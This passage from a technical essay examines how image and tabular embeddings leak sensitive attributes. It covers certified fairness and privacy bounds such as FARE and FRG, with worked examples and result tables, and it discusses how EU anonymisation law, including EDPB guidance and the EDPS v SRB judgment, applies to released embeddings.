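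Stadler and colleagues' experiments are better evidence that ordinary attributes leak. Using about 13,000 face photographs, they trained small networks, each to predict one of 12 attributes, such as smiling, and then tried to infer the other attributes from its embeddings. For every task, the attacker's gain for at least one other attribute was larger than the gain for the task. For instance, the network trained to recognise smiles helped an attacker infer whether a person was White.

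They then used gradient reversal to hide the attribute that leaked most in each case. Its leakage fell, but another attribute always had a larger gain than the task, an effect they compare to whack-a-mole. These leaks are real, but the comparison with the task is a little unfair, because the maximum gain depends on how common each answer is. If 80% of people have the same task label, even a perfect classifier has a gain of only 1.25, while an attribute split evenly between two values can reach 2.

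The formula gives a much larger number than 1.8 for the embeddings hospitals actually share. If an encoder produces a different embedding for each of 370,000 radiographs, $G$ is 370,000. The attribute with this gain is which radiograph the embedding came from. An attacker who has the public encoder and a named copy of the radiograph can identify it with certainty, so the leak is a real privacy problem.

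If a release has only $k$ possible embeddings, no attribute can have a gain above $k$, whatever else the attacker knows. An attacker without the embedding could pick one of the $k$ values at random and proceed as if it were the real one. The pick would be right one time in $k$, so this attacker succeeds at least $1/k$ as often as one who has the embedding. With six possible embeddings, someone with a one in 30,000 chance of guessing a patient's date of birth could improve it to at most six in 30,000. But an evenly split attribute such as sex needs a gain of only 2 for complete disclosure, so a limit of 6 does not protect it.

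### One named attribute and every classifier

Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2023), in *FARE*, showed that an encoder with few possible outputs also allows a useful certificate for a single named attribute. Their encoder is a decision tree, which sorts people into cells by testing features of their data. Everyone in a cell gets the same embedding. In one example with six cells, one cell contained everyone over 24 who had at least a bachelor's degree and worked in management, business or science.

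A classifier that sees only the cell can do no more than choose an answer for each one. The worst classifier is therefore easy to find. It says yes in every cell that contains a larger share of the first group than of the second. If $p_i$ and $q_i$ are the shares of the two groups in cell $i$, the difference between the groups' rates of positive decisions is

$$\Delta=\sum_{i:\,p_i>q_i}(p_i-q_i)$$

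This is the largest possible demographic parity gap. A neural network can't produce a larger one, however big it is.

As an illustration, suppose there are two cells, and 60% of one group and 50% of the other fall in the first. Saying yes only in the first cell gives a gap of 0.10, and so does saying yes only in the second. No classifier can do worse on these people. But the custodian knows the shares only from a sample, say 1,000 people per group who played no part in building the tree. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far a measured share is likely to be from the true one. The probability of an error larger than $t$ is at most $2e^{-2nt^2}$, which is 2.5% for $n=1{,}000$ and $t\approx0.047$. With at least 95% confidence, both errors are smaller than that, so the true gap is at most

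$$0.10+2\times0.047\approx0.19$$

With 100,000 people per group, the limit would be about 0.11.

FARE's own calculation uses exact binomial intervals to put an upper limit on how uneven the mix of groups could be in each cell, then uses Hoeffding's inequality on separate data to combine the cells. The total confidence is again 95%. Adding cells loosens the overall limit, because each cell then contains fewer people and gets a smaller share of the permitted 5% chance of error.

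The table shows this for one setting of the method, using census data from California. The task is to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000, and the attribute to hide is sex. The measured gap comes from an ordinary small neural network.

| Maximum number of cells | Accuracy | Measured gap | Certified gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 78.6% | 0.029 | 0.067 |
| 8 | 80.0% | 0.057 | 0.113 |
| 20 | 80.3% | 0.045 | 0.144 |
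| 50 | 80.5% | 0.049 | 0.191 |

Increasing the number of cells from eight to 50 adds only half a point of accuracy and raises the certified gap by about 70%, although the measured gap hardly changes. The two gaps differ partly because of sampling error and partly because the certificate also has to cover classifiers that are less fair than the one in the table.

Jovanović and colleagues checked this on health insurance records, with age (split at 60) as the sensitive attribute. A classifier trained on one set of embeddings was 79.3% accurate and had a gap of 26.2 percentage points, below the certificate of 39.1 points. They then trained 24 other classifiers on the same embeddings, half of them to be as unfair as possible, and all had gaps below the certificate.

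The certificate also limits privacy loss, through the relation that Madras and colleagues used. No attacker who sees only these embeddings can identify the age group with balanced accuracy above (1 + 0.391)/2, or about 70%. Repeating the calculation within each task label covers an attacker who knows the label. The per-label certificates were looser on the health records, particularly for the more accurate classifiers.

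### The price of a certificate

The best accuracy with FARE was up to 1.5 percentage points lower than with the original data. The loss of accuracy was often larger on new tasks, which matter more for a reusable embedding. Jovanović and colleagues tested five tasks that the encoder hadn't been trained for, comparing FARE with three methods that offer no such certificate. With the measured gap limited to 0.20, FARE was between 0.5 and 5.6 points less accurate than the best of the other methods, and the certificates for its embeddings were between 0.48 and 0.73, too high to be reassuring. With the limit at 0.05, FARE was at least as accurate as the best of the others on four tasks, and on the fifth none of the others stayed within the limit.

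These results are for tables of personal data. FARE's counting method works for any encoder with a finite number of outputs, so a hospital could in principle sort the embeddings from a public encoder into clusters and release only each patient's cluster number. Jovanović and colleagues tried clustering on the Californian data, using two to 500 clusters. Both the measured and the certified gaps were much worse than with trees, because the clustering did not account for sex. A recipient would also get one cluster number instead of 4,096 numbers per image, which would rule out many uses.

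*Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method called FRG that doesn't limit the embedding to a few values. The custodian chooses the largest acceptable gap and the confidence level. FRG trains an encoder, then trains an adversary to predict the sensitive attribute from the encoder's embeddings. It measures the adversary's gap on people whose data it set aside for this test. If the upper confidence limit on the gap is below the chosen maximum, the custodian gets the encoder. Otherwise the method returns "No Solution Found". It doesn't test another encoder on the same people, because with enough attempts one would pass by luck.

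Luo and colleagues allowed a 10% chance of failure and tested the method on three datasets, training it 20 times for each setting. The method kept the gap below the chosen maximum in at least 90% of runs and found a solution in at least 90% of runs. FARE also kept the gap below the maximum, but the upper bounds it certified were often several times larger than that maximum.

FRG's tighter limits depend on the stronger assumption that the adversary is the best possible one. In practice, the adversary is a trained network. In Akbari and colleagues' erasure experiment, MLPs failed to predict what an SVM could predict with about 80% accuracy. A test that relied on those MLPs could have certified a gap near zero for embeddings that allow a gap of about 0.6. Luo and colleagues also examined limits that don't need the assumption, but found them too loose to be practical.

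The FRG test doesn't depend on how the encoder was trained, so a custodian could apply it to a pretrained image encoder, though the same uncertainty about the adversary would remain. Luo and colleagues ran their experiments on encoders they had trained on census and health data.

*Simple and Effective Specialized Representations for Fair Classifiers* (2025) avoids the problem by limiting its guarantee to logistic classifiers. Because their loss is convex, training can reliably find the best one, and no other logistic classifier can extract more of the attribute. The embedding may still contain the attribute in a form that an MLP could use, so the guarantee is of little use to a custodian who doesn't control what recipients train.

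### When the population changes

A certificate based on a sample applies only to the population that the sample came from. The gap stays the same if the next hospital has more women, as long as men and women there are spread over the cells as before. But if the women there are older or sicker, their shares of the cells may change. In the two-cell example, shares of 70% and 50% would give a gap of 0.20, above the certified 0.19.

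A small change in the population can widen the gap only by a limited amount. If restoring the old shares would mean moving 5% of each group to different cells, the gap can have grown by at most 0.10. But the custodian can't know that the figure is 5% without data from the new population, including people's sensitive attributes. Jovanović and colleagues trained FARE on Californian data from 2015 and found somewhat worse results on data from 2016. Luo and colleagues note that their guarantee still holds if the task labels change, because it covers every possible task, but they leave changes in the inputs or the groups to future work.

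A guarantee can hold for every population if it comes from randomness in the encoder instead of from a sample. Local differential privacy, for example, limits how much more likely any released embedding is for one input than for another. Stadler and colleagues proved that the same factor limits how much the embedding can improve a guess about any attribute.

Such guarantees also limit how well a classifier can perform its intended task. Suppose a hospital promised that the share of patients any classifier flagged would differ by at most 10 percentage points between any two groups, however the groups were defined. Patients with and without a pneumothorax are two such groups, so a detector that flagged 55% of patients with a pneumothorax would also have to flag at least 45% of those without one, which would make it almost useless.

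### The legal test of anonymity

Under European data protection law, information is anonymous if it doesn't relate to a person who is identified or could be identified by means that someone is reasonably likely to use. The law doesn't require a mathematical proof of this. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) applies the test to AI models trained on personal data. A model counts as anonymous only if, for every person in the training data, the risk that somebody extracts their data from the model itself and the risk that somebody obtains it by querying the model are both insignificant. The opinion gives no numerical threshold, and regulators decide each case separately. They may expect more testing of a public model than of one that only employees can use. Resistance to known attacks is evidence of protection only against those attacks, which is consistent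 with the experience with noise defences on text embeddings.

This opinion concerns the people whose data trained the model. If a hospital runs its patients' radiographs through a public encoder, those patients' data usually wasn't used to train it. The opinion is then relevant to the encoder, while the patients' embeddings fall under the general rules on anonymous data. The EDPB explained those rules in its draft guidelines of July 2026, which were open for consultation until October 30, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026).

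Data that meet all three of the guidelines' criteria can be considered anonymous. Data that fail one need further analysis, but aren't automatically personal. "No Record Isolation" means that no combination of values in the data belongs to only one person. An embedding with 4,096 numbers will almost certainly fail this criterion. A FARE cell shared by 1,000 people would pass if nothing else in the file separates them. "No Linkage" concerns matching a record to other data about the same person. Bajar and colleagues did this with most brain scans for several encoders.

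"No Inference" allows conclusions about the population but not about an identifiable person in the data. One way to tell them apart is to produce the release again without that person's record and check whether the inference still works. A recipient could still learn from the embeddings that chest tubes are common among patients with a pneumothorax, but an attacker could no longer detect a tube from that person's embedding because it would be missing from the release.

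This standard is stricter than the certificates in one respect. A dataset is anonymous only if the risk is insignificant for everyone in it, and an attack can succeed by identifying a single person. FARE's certificate limits the difference between group averages, so it could be valid for a release that completely exposes one patient in 10,000. But under the guidelines, an attack isn't effective if the attacker is right about one person and can't tell which one.

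The legal test is more lenient in another respect, because a custodian judges anonymity separately for each relevant party and doesn't have to account for every conceivable attacker. This approach draws on *EDPS v SRB*, a 2025 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice. But suppose a hospital gives patient data to a research institute. If the institute is reasonably likely to pass the data to someone who may be able to identify the patients, the data are personal for that transfer and indirectly for the institute too. If the hospital can still identify the patients, it also has to treat its own copy as personal data.

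The scope of the judgment is disputed. *Cracking the Anonymisation Test* (Stalla-Bourdillon, 2026) reports that the European Commission put its own interpretation into a proposed regulation, the Digital Omnibus. The Council of the European Union rejected that approach in February 2026, after a negative opinion from the EDPB and the data protection supervisor for EU institutions.

Anonymity can also be temporary. The EDPB expects AI agents to make re-identification cheaper and recommends repeating the assessment periodically. If the risk of re-identification is no longer insignificant, the data become personal again, and anyone who decides how to use a copy is accountable for that use.
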